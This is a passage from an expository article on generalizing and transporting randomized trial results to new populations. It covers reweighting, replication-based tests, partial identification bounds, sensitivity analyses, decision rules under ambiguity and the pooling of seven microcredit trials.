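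The last option is to extrapolate, which keeps the original target population but requires an assumption about how the effect changes outside the range of the trial data. Suppose a trial enrolled people up to age 60 and found effects of 2 points at 40, 4 at 50 and 6 at 60. A straight line predicts 10 points at 80. A model built from decision trees, which sort people into groups and don't continue trends past the edge of the data, would predict about 6. The trial data can't show which prediction is closer, and frail patients might benefit less than either model predicts.

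A newer line of work avoids modelling participation. In *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport*, Burman, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) use optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, where similar people count as close together. Trial participants who resemble nobody in the target get little weight. Burman and colleagues prove that the standard, smoothed version of this technique gives biased weights, and that the bias doesn't shrink as the samples grow. They remove it by requiring the weighted trial averages of chosen functions of the covariates to equal the target averages. Their method was more reliable than participation models in simulations where those models did poorly, but it still requires the trial to cover every kind of person in the target.

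### From an HIV trial to the country

One of the first applications used ACTG 320, an American trial that enrolled 1,156 adults with HIV in 1996. The trial assigned 577 to highly active antiretroviral therapy, then a new combination of drugs, and 579 to a largely ineffective combination, and followed them for 52 weeks. In *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, Cole and Stuart (2010) asked what the effect would have been among people in the United States infected with HIV in 2006, using the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's estimates of that population. They used logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of being in the trial, then weighted each participant by the inverse of that probability.

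*Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* reports that several trials by the same research network had enrolled too few African-American and Hispanic women and too few patients over 40, which gave reason to expect a difference in the target population. Cole and Stuart found that the trial's result held there but was 12% weaker. The therapy's advantage was large enough that a correction of this size would hardly change a doctor's decision.

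The researchers said their result depended on having measured, and correctly modelled, whatever influenced both participation and the size of the effect. Positivity is also in doubt for some patients. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites an estimate that eligibility rules would have excluded 28% to 68% of the HIV-positive women in one cohort from such trials. Because the treatments date from 1996, the result describes how people infected in 2006 would have fared on those drugs, not on the ones doctors were prescribing by then.

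### From 150 heart patients to two larger groups

Zou and colleagues used CODIACS, a trial of depression care after a heart emergency. It enrolled 150 patients at five centres, and 73 of them received the programme. Over six months, depression scores, measured on a scale from 0 to 63, fell by 2.2 points more with the programme than with usual care.

The two target groups came from the American collection of health records, which is called All of Us. In one group of 389 people, depression began two to six months after the emergency, as in the trial. In the other, of 956, it began at any time from two months on. Both differed a great deal from the trial's patients:

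| | Share of trial patients | Share of the 389 target patients | Programme's benefit in the trial (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42% | 60% | 4.6 |
| Men | 58% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Black patients | 33% | 14% | −1.0 |
| Other patients | 67% | 86% | 3.7 |

The last column comes from subtracting the average changes that Zou and colleagues report for each subgroup. Reweighting by sex alone or by race alone would raise the estimated benefit from 2.2 points to about 3.0. Reweighting by type of heart emergency would also raise it. But these subgroups are small. Only 23 Black patients received the programme, so the apparent harm to them could easily be due to chance, and reweighting would carry any such error into the estimate for the target population.

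Zou and colleagues tried many estimators on the same data. For the group of 389, the results were:

| | Estimated benefit (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome models with treatment as one predictor among many | 2.6 to 2.7 | includes zero |
| Weighting | 3.7 | −0.3 to 7.8 |
| Doubly robust | 5.0 | 1.1 to 9.0 |
| Zou and colleagues' preferred model | 5.1 | 0.4 to 9.8 |

The estimators share the same assumptions about the two populations, so the spread from 2.6 to 5.1 comes from the modelling. Models of the first kind discourage complicated patterns to avoid overfitting, and with 150 patients they can smooth away real differences in benefit. Zou and colleagues' model has a separate part for the treatment's effect, which includes a smooth curve relating benefit to a person's estimated chance of being in the trial. Beyond the trial's range, the curve continues as a straight line on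 a transformed scale. In the trial, patients with a low chance of participation benefited more. Many people in the target population have a lower chance than anyone in the trial, so the model predicts an even larger benefit for them.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this relies heavily on the trend continuing. The agreement with the doubly robust estimate is some support, but with intervals this wide the two could have agreed by luck. The six characteristics they tabulate don't include how severe the depression was at the start, which could well affect how much the programme helps. The calculation also treats the All of Us patients as a random sample of the target population, although people joined by volunteering or through participating health care providers. Nobody in either group had received the programme as part of the study, so there was no result in the target population to compare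 with the 5.1 points.

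## Does adjusting for measured differences predict the result at a new site?

Like Zou and colleagues, most analysts who transport an effect cannot check their estimate against a result from the target, because nobody has run the experiment there. Projects in which many laboratories run the same experiment offer a way to test the method. An analyst treats one laboratory as the source and another as the target, and predicts the target's result from the source's data and the target's covariates, without using the target's outcomes. The analyst then compares the prediction with the target's actual result.

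### Two replication projects

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, applied this test to two large projects in psychology. In Many Labs 1, researchers at 36 sites repeated a set of classic and newer experiments, including one on whether people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a loss rather than a gain. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested hypotheses about moral judgement in 29 populations around the world. Together the projects supplied 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The covariates were demographic variables such as political ideology, gender, age, education and income.

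The Pipeline project's leaders invited laboratories with access to people in whom the original finding should, in theory, replicate. Laboratories that volunteered for Many Labs 1 did not have to meet this condition. In both projects, the laboratories followed the same procedure as closely as they could, so the treatment and the outcome measure were nearly the same at every site. The sites differed mainly in the people and their surroundings.

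### How much of the gap reweighting removed

The difference between the effects at two sites has two parts. Using stars for the target, as before:

effect* − effect = Σ_z effect(z) [P*(z) − P(z)] + Σ_z P*(z) [effect*(z) − effect(z)]

The first sum comes from the difference between the two sites in their mix of measured covariates, and reweighting removes it. The second sum, the remainder, comes from people with the same measured covariates responding differently at the two sites. It is zero under conditional invariance.

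In the earlier example, the average effect was 4.4 points in Los Angeles, and reweighting by age gave a prediction of 6.8 for New York. Suppose a trial in New York then found 5.0. The effect is 0.6 points larger there because age adds 2.4 and everything else subtracts 1.8. The unadjusted Los Angeles result would be off by 0.6 points and the reweighted one by 1.8, so correcting for a real difference can make a prediction worse.

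Every trial also has some chance error, so a gap between two sites may be partly noise. Jin and colleagues therefore used prediction intervals for the target experiment's estimate, which allow for chance error in both experiments. If the assumptions behind 95% intervals are correct, about 95% of the target estimates should fall inside them. A single miss could easily be chance, but if the share inside is clearly below 95% over many pairs of sites, that is evidence against the assumptions.

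They first built intervals that assumed no difference between the sites. These contained the target estimate less than 95% of the time in both projects, so the sites differed by more than chance. They then adjusted for the covariates with a doubly robust estimator and with entropy balancing, which chooses weights that make the covariate averages match while keeping the weights as equal as possible. The adjusted intervals also contained the target estimate less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than the unadjusted ones, because they understated the uncertainty remaining after adjustment. Reweighting also did not reliably bring the estimates themselves closer to the target's result.

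The comparisons are not independent, because each site appears in many of them. A hypothesis tested at 36 sites yields 1,260 pairs of source and target, and a single unusual site affects 70 of them. The agreement across two projects and many hypotheses is stronger evidence than the number of pairs.

Jin and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Lu, Ben-Michael, Feller and Miratrix of American welfare-to-work experiments, which are closer to real policy than a psychology survey is. Differences in the covariates explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. Kern, Stuart and colleagues had a more favourable result in 2016, when they found that adjusted estimates in another multi-site dataset were right on average across the sites. But errors of +5 points at one site and −5 at another average to zero, so estimates can be right on average and still be 5 points off at each site.

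A later trial in the population the decision concerns would be a stricter check. The lung-screening survey described earlier provided only part of this check. It showed that the standard method had predicted far too few deaths among unscreened people, but it could not measure the effect of screening.

These results are evidence against adjusting for whatever demographic variables are available and assuming that is enough. They don't show that reweighting would fail with better covariates. Nobody chose age and income as likely modifiers of the effect of, say, describing an outcome as a loss. Adjusting for tumour stage in a cancer trial might leave much less of the difference between sites unexplained.

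### The same pattern in prediction

Machine-learning researchers had found something similar when they moved predictive models between populations. WhyShift, a benchmark published in 2023, covers five datasets, each a table of cases and their characteristics. Across 86,000 model configurations, the most common shift between populations was in how the characteristics related to the outcome, rather than in the mix of cases.

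This is weaker evidence about treatment effects than it may seem, because similar people can have different outcomes in two settings and still gain equally from a treatment.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tests a way to cope with these changes on 7,650 transfers from one place to another in three datasets. The method uses a language model to turn each record into a list of numbers, and it can add information about the place to make up for unrecorded variables.

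Extra variables may also help even when they don't cause the outcome. In 16 prediction tasks, models that used every available variable predicted better in new populations than models restricted to likely causes. *When Shift Happens* (2025) explains such results by hidden causes whose distribution changes between settings. A variable that carries information about a hidden cause can improve the prediction. Using such variables is riskier when transporting a treatment effect. In the earlier example, language skill carried information about age, and reweighting by it gave the wrong answer.

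### Measured differences as a guide to unmeasured ones

More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues also found that the remaining difference between sites was usually smaller than the part due to measured covariates, once they put both on a common scale. Earlier studies had suggested the opposite. The remainder tended to be larger between sites whose covariates differed more.

For the covariates, the scale is the typical difference between the two sites' averages, in standard deviations:

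t = √[(1/L) Σ_ℓ (mean*_ℓ − mean_ℓ)² / variance_ℓ]

Here L is the number of covariates, and the formula assumes they are roughly uncorrelated, as they were in these projects. If five covariates differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 standard deviations, t is about 0.3.

The remainder is also measured in units of a standard deviation, s. In an experiment that assigns treatment by a fair coin flip, each treated person can have a score of twice their outcome, and each untreated person a score of minus twice theirs. The average score estimates the treatment effect, and s is the standard deviation of the part of the scores that covariates don't predict.

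The remainder can be larger in points but smaller in standard deviations. Suppose the covariates barely predict the effect, so that the predicted part of the scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, while s is 40.

| | Shift in standard deviations | Size of one standard deviation (points) | Change in the effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured covariates | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Remainder | 0.1 | 40 | 4.0 |

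Reweighting would correct 0.6 points and leave 4.0 points uncorrected. Even so, the people at the two sites differ more in their measured characteristics than in whatever produced the remaining 4.0 points.

On this scale, the covariate shift exceeded the remainder for most pairs of sites. Both were generally larger between an American and a foreign site than between two American ones. But when Jin and colleagues tried measures that weren't standardized or were numerically unstable, the pattern disappeared or the intervals became much wider.

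### Random shifts

Jin and colleagues offer a model to explain why a difference in age or politics could be informative about differences that nobody measured. In the model, the sites differ because of many small random changes. It divides the source population into a very large number of equal slices, according to people's measured and unmeasured characteristics. Each slice then becomes somewhat more or less common in the target at random, independently of the others. The experimenters assign treatment with the same probability at both sites.

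Because the accidents don't favour any direction, they disturb measured and unmeasured characteristics about equally. For any quantity ψ, such as age or the treatment score, the difference between the two sites' sample averages then has approximately this variance:

(1/n + 1/n*) Var(ψ) + δ² Var(E[ψ | X, U])

The first term is ordinary sampling error, with n people in the source and n* in the target. The second term is the extra variation due to the shift, where δ is the strength of the disturbance, X is the measured characteristics and U is the unmeasured ones. This term includes only the part of ψ that people's characteristics account for.

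Characteristics account for all the variation in age, since age is one of them. They account for less of the variation in the treatment scores, because much of it comes from the coin flip, which works the same way at every site. If characteristics account for a quarter of the variance in the unexplained part of the scores, a random shift moves the average of that part by half as many standard deviations as it moves average age, because the square root of 1/4 is 1/2.

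The model fits the pattern, but Jin and colleagues show that a more familiar random-effects model can produce a similar result if measured and hidden characteristics vary by comparable amounts. In that model, each site's characteristics are drawn from a common distribution.

### Intervals built from the covariate shift

If the remainder is no larger than the covariate shift, the target estimate should lie within

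reweighted estimate ± t × s

An analyst can calculate this without outcome data from the target. In the invented case, t × s is 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. With 400 people at each site, a 95% interval that assumed identical populations would be only about ±5.5 points.

Across both projects, these intervals contained about 95% or more of the target estimates for most hypotheses. Intervals based on the worst shift that was plausible given the data also reached 95% coverage, but they were much wider, even though Jin and colleagues set their limits using target outcomes that an analyst would not normally have.

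The random-shift model does not by itself guarantee 95% coverage. If two sites with 400 people each sampled exactly the same population, t would reflect only chance and be about 0.07. The interval would then be ±2.8 points, which is one standard error, and would contain the target estimate only about two-thirds of the time. Coverage reached 95% in these projects because the sites differed enough in their covariates to make the intervals wide. An analyst with two very similar samples should not rely on that figure.

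The analyst can replace the limits of −1 and +1 with measured ones only if other experiments have been run at the same sites. For each earlier hypothesis and each pair of sites, the analyst divides the standardized remainder by the covariate shift, then finds the range of the middle 95% of these ratios. If the range is −0.6 to 0.5, the interval for a new hypothesis runs from 0.6 × t × s below the reweighted estimate to 0.5 × t × s above it. Jin and colleagues calibrated on a random selection of hypotheses and tested the intervals on the rest. Coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as short as intervals calibrated on the true ratios for the hypothesis being tested.

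### When somebody chose the differences

Treating differences between sites as random accidents is reasonable for laboratories that copy one another imperfectly, but less so for sites chosen deliberately. Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with four hypotheses on 13 online and offline panels that other researchers had selected because they expected them to differ. Adjusting for covariates was again not enough to predict the result at a new site. The covariate shift again exceeded the remainder for most pairs, this time by a wider margin, so the ± t × s intervals had good coverage but were wider than necessary. The margin was probably wider because researchers who want diverse panels choose them for visible differences such as age and education, which makes t large without changing hidden characteristics as much.

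All these tests leave out some of the differences that matter most outside research. Laboratories that have agreed to follow a protocol resemble each other more than they resemble an overstretched clinic. If the clinic delivers the treatment differently, its patients' covariates won't show that. Jin and colleagues exclude studies that deliberately vary the procedure or the materials. Participants at every site also know they are in a study. If the trial engagement effects that Chiu and Dahabreh describe are the same at every site, comparing sites can't reveal them, however many there are.

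The method can also fail when researchers use quotas to match the target sample to the source sample. If the two samples have exactly the same distribution of age, sex, education, income and politics, t is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the groups may differ in ways the quotas didn't cover. Jin and colleagues say that the covariates can't indicate the size of the hidden shift in this case, and that researchers may need a worst-case analysis, which assumes a limit on how far the outcomes could have shifted.

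## What can still be said when unmeasured differences remain?

Reweighting gives a single answer only under conditional invariance and positivity. An analyst who doubts either assumption can still work out a range of possible effects. Econometricians call this partial identification, which means finding every value that the data and the assumptions allow when they don't determine a single one.

### Bounds that assume almost nothing

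Suppose a trial measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as recovery, and 30% of the target population is of a kind absent from the trial. Among the other 70%, the treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.10, or 10 percentage points, and the analyst is willing to carry that figure over. The trial has no data on the missing 30%, but no treatment can change a recovery rate by more than 100 points in either direction. The effect in the whole target population therefore lies between

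0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.23

and

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37

The range is 60 points wide, twice the missing share, no matter how many people the trial enrolled. This calculation gives no range for an outcome without natural limits, such as income.

Assumptions about the missing group narrow the range:

| What the analyst assumes about the missing group | Effect in that group (points) | Effect in the whole target (points) |
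|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 to 100 | −23 to 37 |
| 20% of them recover without treatment | −20 to 80 | 1 to 31 |
| The treatment does them no harm on average | 0 to 100 | 7 to 37 |
| Their effect is within 5 points of the others' | 5 to 15 | 8.5 to 11.5 |
| Their effect equals the others' | 10 | 10 |

The second row could come from health records instead of a guess. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that more data of the same kind cannot solve a problem like this one. Solving it requires either a different kind of data or an assumption.

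The fourth row is a bounded-variation assumption, which limits how much two groups may differ. Dominitz and Manski's example is election polling, where response rates in the United States are often below 2%. If 2% of the people contacted respond and half of them favour a candidate, the candidate's support among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. If support among non-respondents differs from support among respondents by at most 5 points, overall support is between 45% and 55%.

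The economist Charles Manski calls the trade-off in the table the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less believable as the analyst assumes more. Few people could defend the last row, though almost anyone would accept the first. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski criticizes "incredible certitude", the reporting of exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. One form is "wishful extrapolation", where researchers use untenable assumptions to carry a finding somewhere new. He blames incentives, since other scientists reward strong findings and the public wants simple recommendations.

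A range is not necessarily more trustworthy than a single number. Someone has to justify the 5 points in the fourth row, and if the true difference is 20 points, the range from 8.5 to 11.5 is wrong. Publishing the whole table instead of one row is therefore better. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends a similar procedure of starting with what the data alone imply and then adding assumptions, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from each.

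### Error as a product

The other common worry is that an unmeasured effect modifier is more common in one setting than in the other, even though the trial included every kind of person researchers measured. Sensitivity analysis calculates how the answer changes as an assumption fails by larger amounts. The analyst has to supply those amounts, called sensitivity parameters, because they cannot be estimated from the data.

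For a single yes-or-no modifier, the error in the reweighted estimate is a product:

error = (difference the modifier makes to the effect) × (difference in its prevalence)

Suppose a rehabilitation programme improves scores by 8 points more for people who live with a partner than for those who live alone. Among people with the same measured covariates, living with a partner is 25 percentage points more common in the target population than in the trial. The reweighted estimate is 8 × 0.25 = 2 points too low. An analyst who doesn't know either difference, but can defend 8 points and 25 percentage points as upper limits on their size, can report the estimate plus or minus 2 points.

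*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* proves a more general version in which both factors may vary with the covariates:

target effect = reweighted estimate + Σ_z P*(z) β(z) Δ(z)

Among people with covariates z, β(z) is the change in the effect per unit of the modifier, and Δ(z) is the modifier's average in the target population minus its average in the trial. The formula assumes that the effect changes linearly with the modifier, which is always true for a yes-or-no modifier but may not be true for one like income.

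### When only the trial recorded the modifier

The product is easiest to use when the trial measured the modifier and the target's records didn't. The trial can then supply the first factor. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, use a model in which the effect depends on a modifier Z that researchers recorded in both places and a modifier V that they recorded only in the trial:

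target effect = b₀ + b₁ × (average of Z in the target) + b₂ × (average of V in the target)

The analyst estimates the three coefficients from the trial, takes the average of Z from the target's records and tries a range of plausible values for the average of V.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrated this with ACTG 320, the HIV trial that Cole and Stuart had reweighted to the American population. The outcome was the change in CD4 count, a measure of immune health, over about two months. The target data did not record severe immune suppression, meaning a CD4 count of 50 or lower at the start, which 46% of the trial's participants had. When Nguyen and colleagues varied its prevalence in the target from 20% to 60%, the new therapy's advantage over the old one ranged only from about 36 to 39 cells, with 95% limits of 26 and 51. Because the original data were not public, they used synthetic data designed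 to mimic the trial, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not clinical findings.

The result also shows how hard it is to learn the first factor from a trial. In the unweighted data, the therapy's advantage was about 20 cells for white patients without severe suppression and 41 to 45 cells for everyone else. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the trial to resemble the target, those gaps shrank from more than 20 cells to between 3 and 9. The estimated advantage rose with the prevalence of suppression in the unweighted analysis but fell slightly in the weighted one. Even with 933 participants, the trial did not firmly establish whether suppression modifies the effect.

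Nguyen and colleagues say that their method does not extend to a modifier that is missing from the trial as well as from the target data. This corrects *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016), which had covered that case. The analyst would need to know the modifier's average in the trial after reweighting, which Nguyen and colleagues call too obscure to judge. An analyst may have some idea what share of participants lived with a partner, but not what that share would be after weighting by age, sex and race. The omitted-variable formula has the same problem, because Δ(z), averaged over the target, is the modifier's average in the target minus its reweighted average in the trial.

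### Guessing the total error instead

Often nobody has a particular modifier in mind. The analyst can then skip the modifiers and set a limit on the error they produce together. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, define a bias function for each treatment, which is the average outcome in the trial minus the average outcome in the target among people with the same covariates. Subtracting the function for no treatment from the function for treatment gives

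δ(z) = effect(z) − effect*(z)

so the target effect is the transported estimate minus the average of δ. If δ is zero everywhere, conditional invariance holds. If people who expect to benefit are more likely to join the trial, and they are right, δ is positive and the transported estimate is too high.

They tried this on two centres from a trial of peginterferon, a hepatitis C drug that lowers the number of platelets in the blood. One centre served as the source and the other as the target. Since both had run the trial, they could compare the prediction with the real result. The figures below are adjusted for differences in the patients' characteristics between treatment groups:

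| | Effect on platelet count (thousands) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Source centre | −36 | −56 to −17 |
| Source result transported to the target | −50 | −67 to −32 |
| Target centre's own result | −62 | −85 to −39 |

Transporting the result closed about half the gap between the centres. The remaining gap corresponds to a δ of about 12, but it could easily be due to chance because each centre had fewer than 100 patients. Dahabreh and colleagues had deliberately picked two centres with very different results.

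They vary δ from −60 to 60, which gives target effects from −110 to 10. They based this range on the trial's ten centres, where average platelet counts differed by up to 40 among treated patients and 56 among untreated ones. By the paper's own formula, the estimated effect reaches zero only when δ is about −50, although its 95% interval begins to include zero at around −30. The paper instead says that the estimated effect would change sign if δ were below −25 or −30.

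Subtracting a constant works badly for yes-or-no outcomes, because it can push a risk below 0% or above 100%. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2022) therefore multiplies the odds of the outcome by a factor e^η. Suppose 20% of treated and 30% of untreated patients die in the trial. If the odds of death in the target population are the trial odds multiplied by 1.35 with treatment and divided by 1.35 without it, the risks become 25% and 24%, and a benefit of 10 percentage points turns into a harm of 1 point.

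They applied this to the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which also followed eligible patients who did not enter the trial, and let the factor rise to about 2.7. The estimates moved more for these non-participants than for all eligible patients, because 43% of the eligible patients in the analysis were in the trial, and those patients' results do not depend on any assumption about non-participants.

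### Limiting how wrong the weights can be

A third approach is to allow for errors in the weights. If an unmeasured characteristic is more common in the target than in the trial, participants who have it should get more weight than their measured covariates alone would give them. Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, multiply each participant's weight by an unknown correction, which they assume lies between 1/Γ and Γ. A Γ of 1 means the weights are right, and a Γ of 1.2 means each hidden characteristic may be up to 1.2 times as common, or as rare, in the target as among similar people in the trial. They then compute the largest and smallest effects that these corrections allow.

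Ranges of this kind can be very wide. Suppose half the people in both settings are young and half are old, with these recovery rates in the trial:

| | Young | Old | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the treatment | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Without it | 80% | 20% | 50% |

With Γ at 1.2, and corrections that average 1 in each treatment group, the effect in the target could be anywhere from −6 to 25 points. The upper limit of 25 comes from giving extra weight to treated people who recovered, most of whom are young, and to untreated people who didn't recover, most of whom are old. It therefore partly compares young people with old people, even though the analyst knows the target has the same age mix as the trial.

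Nie and colleagues' main contribution is to exclude such corrections by requiring the corrected weights to match the target's measured covariates in both treatment groups. In the example, this narrows the range to 3–17 points, which no longer includes zero.

Nie and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme that several counties had evaluated in separate trials. They used the Los Angeles trial to predict the programme's effect on income in Riverside, and vice versa. Matching the covariates made the ranges meaningfully narrower. The ranges included the actual results once Γ was large enough, but they widen as Γ grows, so they would eventually include the right answer anyway. An analyst without a trial in Riverside would have to choose Γ in advance, and the paper leaves that choice to experts in the subject.

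### A scale from zero to one

It is hard to say whether a δ of 12 or a Γ of 1.2 is large. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* replaces such quantities with shares of variation, which always lie between 0 and 1. If the modifier makes the same difference to the effect for everyone, and its imbalance doesn't vary with the covariates, then

|error| ≤ σ × √( R²_effect × R²_selection / [π(1 − π)(1 − R²_covariates)] )

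- σ is the standard deviation of individual treatment effects among people with the same covariates.
- R²_effect is the share of that variation due to the hidden modifier.
- R²_selection is the share of the variation in who belongs to the trial, beyond what the covariates explain, that is due to the hidden modifier.
- π is the trial's share of the pooled data.
- R²_covariates is the share of the variation in trial membership that the covariates explain.

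Suppose σ is 10 points, the trial makes up half the pooled data, and the covariates explain 20% of the variation in trial membership. A hidden modifier that explains 10% of the variation in effects and 8% of the remaining variation in membership could then cause an error of at most 2 points.

Solving the formula for the product of the two hidden shares gives the robustness value, the smallest product that could produce an error of a given size. If the reweighted estimate in this example is 4 points, the product needed to cancel it is 0.032. A single modifier would reach that product if it accounted for about 18% of each kind of variation.

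The weak point is σ, the variation in individual effects, which cannot be measured in the trial because nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment. The paper suggests an upper limit based on how much outcomes vary within each treatment group, which is valid only if people who do well with the treatment also tend to do well without it. This limit can also be very large. For a yes-or-no outcome with recovery rates of 60% and 50%, it is 70 points, which would raise the maximum error calculated above from 2 points to 14.

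The only evidence for the method comes from simulated data. When the simulation followed the formula's assumptions, the range contained the true effect once the assumed strength of the modifier reached its actual strength. In a simulation where the modifier's influence varied with a covariate, the range contained the true effect in fewer than 95% of runs, even at the largest strength tested, although the abstract describes the ranges as conservative when the model is wrong.

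### Can measured characteristics set the limits?

Each of these methods needs a number that the data do not supply. Benchmarking bases that number on a measured characteristic. The analyst treats age, for example, as unmeasured, then calculates how much of trial membership and of the variation in effects it explains beyond the other covariates. If age is the strongest known modifier, and only a much stronger one could cancel the result, the result looks fairly safe. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, offers a similar procedure for weighted estimates, along with summaries of how well a result would withstand "killer confounders", and applies them to job training experiments.

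In the omitted-variable paper's example, the robustness value is 0.04 and the product for age is 0.02, so a hidden modifier would have to be "twice as strong" as age to reverse the sign of the effect. But the error grows with the square root of the product, so a hidden modifier only as strong as age could still cancel about 70% of the estimated effect.

Measured characteristics may also be a poor guide to unmeasured ones. In the welfare-to-work experiments that Lu and colleagues studied, the covariates explained so little of the discrepancies between sites that a benchmark based on them would have understated the hidden differences. Jin and colleagues' finding that measured shifts usually exceeded the remainder is some evidence for benchmarking, but it holds only on their standardized scale and for the kinds of site they studied.

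The benchmark is an estimate, and often a bad one. Nguyen and colleagues note that trials usually lack the statistical power to investigate effect modifiers, and their own HIV example shows how unstable the estimates can be. If a trial misses a real difference in treatment effect between young and old, the benchmark for age will be close to zero, and the result will seem robust whether or not it is. The comparison is also uneven, because the benchmark is a single variable and the hidden modifier in the formula may have to represent all the unmeasured ones.

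Where results from other sites exist, they are probably a better source of limits, because they reflect unmeasured as well as measured differences. Dahabreh and colleagues suggest looking at how much effects vary across similar studies in other populations, as well as across subgroups of the trial.

### Adopt, reject or gather more data

A range of possible effects can be enough to make a decision, even when the exact effect is unknown. Suppose a health service considers the treatment from the first example worthwhile if it raises recovery by more than 5 points. That threshold depends on costs, side effects and the value of a recovery, so no trial can determine it. If the range is 8.5 to 11.5 points, the service should adopt the treatment, whereas it should reject the treatment if the range were 1 to 4 points. In both cases one option is better at every value in the range, and Dominitz and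 Manski report near-universal agreement that a decision maker should then discard the worse option.

With a range from −23 to 37 points, neither option is always better. After subtracting the threshold, adopting the treatment could cost 28 points or gain 32. Dominitz and Manski say that there is no single best way to choose in this situation, only reasonable ways, and three common rules disagree:

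- Choosing the option with the better worst case means rejecting the treatment, because rejecting it can't make anyone worse off than they are now.
- Minimizing the largest possible regret means adopting it. A mistaken adoption would cost 28 points, while a mistaken rejection would forgo 32.
- Treating every value in the range as equally likely also means adopting it, because the average effect is then 7 points. Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for choosing such probabilities.

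Manski also describes the convention in medicine of keeping the existing treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. That convention favours the existing treatment regardless of how much harm would result from wrongly keeping it or wrongly replacing it.

It often helps to find the point at which the decision would change. In this example, adopting the treatment is the right choice unless it lowers recovery in the missing group by more than about 7 points, which would put a gap of 17 points between its effect on that group and its effect on everyone else. People who disagree about whether the gap is 5 points or 10 can therefore still agree to adopt the treatment. Anyone who thinks a gap of 17 points is plausible has a reason to collect more data.

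They can also use the range to decide which data to collect. Enrolling more people of the kinds already in the trial would not narrow the 60-point range. A new trial with only 200 people from the missing group would estimate their effect to within about 14 points either way, which would narrow the range for the whole target from 30 points either side of its centre to about 4. In the HIV example, a larger trial would be more useful than a survey of immune suppression in the target population, because the survey would remove an uncertainty of about 3 cells, while the 95% limits are 25 cells apart.

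If the health service can't wait, it could offer the treatment to half the population, chosen by lottery. It would then lose at most 16 points on average compared with the best decision in hindsight, instead of 28 or 32. The lottery would also be a randomized experiment in the target population, including the people missing from the original trial.

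## What did pooling the seven microcredit trials show about the next site?

Most of the methods so far start from one trial and estimate how its result might change elsewhere. When researchers have run much the same experiment in several places, they can also measure how much the effect varied and use that to predict how far the effect in the next place might be from the average.

Microcredit means small loans to poor households. Muhammad Yunus, who won the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize for promoting it, argued that the loans let poor entrepreneurs expand their businesses and that even beggars could start one. Critics feared that borrowers would take on debts they couldn't repay. By early 2015, researchers had published seven randomized trials of microcredit. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) combined the household records from all seven to estimate the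 average effect and how much it varied between sites.

| | Yearly interest | Loan size (share of average national income per person) | What researchers randomized | Length (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 22% | 9% | Individuals | 14 |
| Ethiopia | 12% | 118% | Communities | 36 |
| India | 24% | 22% | Communities | 40 |
| Mexico | 100% | 6% | Communities | 16 |
| Mongolia | 24% | 36% | Communities | 19 |
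| Morocco | 13.5% | 21% | Communities | 24 |
| Philippines | 63% | 24% | Individuals | 36 |

In the five community trials, lenders expanded into randomly chosen places, usually by opening branches. The researchers measured the effect of access to loans, so their figures include households that never borrowed. In Bosnia and the Philippines, lenders offered loans to randomly selected marginal applicants, and more than 80% accepted. The Mexican trial sampled only women who owned a business or wanted to start one, while the Ethiopian trial used a random sample of households.

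### Rubin's model

In 1981, the statistician Donald Rubin proposed a model for experiments run in parallel. It has two levels:

estimate_k ~ N(τ_k, se_k²)

τ_k ~ N(τ, σ²)

Here k numbers the sites, τ_k is the true average effect at site k, and N(a, b²) is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean a and standard deviation b. In the first line, each trial's estimate differs from the true effect at its site by chance, typically by about its standard error, se_k. In the second, the true effects vary around an overall mean τ, with a between-site spread of σ.

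The estimates vary more than the true effects do because they also include sampling error. If every trial has a standard error of 10 and the true effects have a spread of 8, the estimates have a spread of √(8² + 10²), or about 12.8. Someone who judged by the spread of the published estimates would overestimate how much the treatment's effect depends on the place.

The model corrects for this by moving each site's estimate towards the overall mean, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose one site has an estimate of 20 with a standard error of 10, the overall mean is 5 and the between-site spread is 8. The pooling factor is the share of the variance that comes from sampling:

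ω = se² / (σ² + se²) = 100 / (64 + 100) = 0.61

The new estimate for the site is 0.61 × 5 + 0.39 × 20, or about 10.9. An estimate of 20 is high for this group of sites, so chance probably raised it. If σ were zero, the factor would be 1 and every site's new estimate would be the overall mean, which is full pooling. If σ were very large, the factor would be close to 0 and each site's estimate would barely change.

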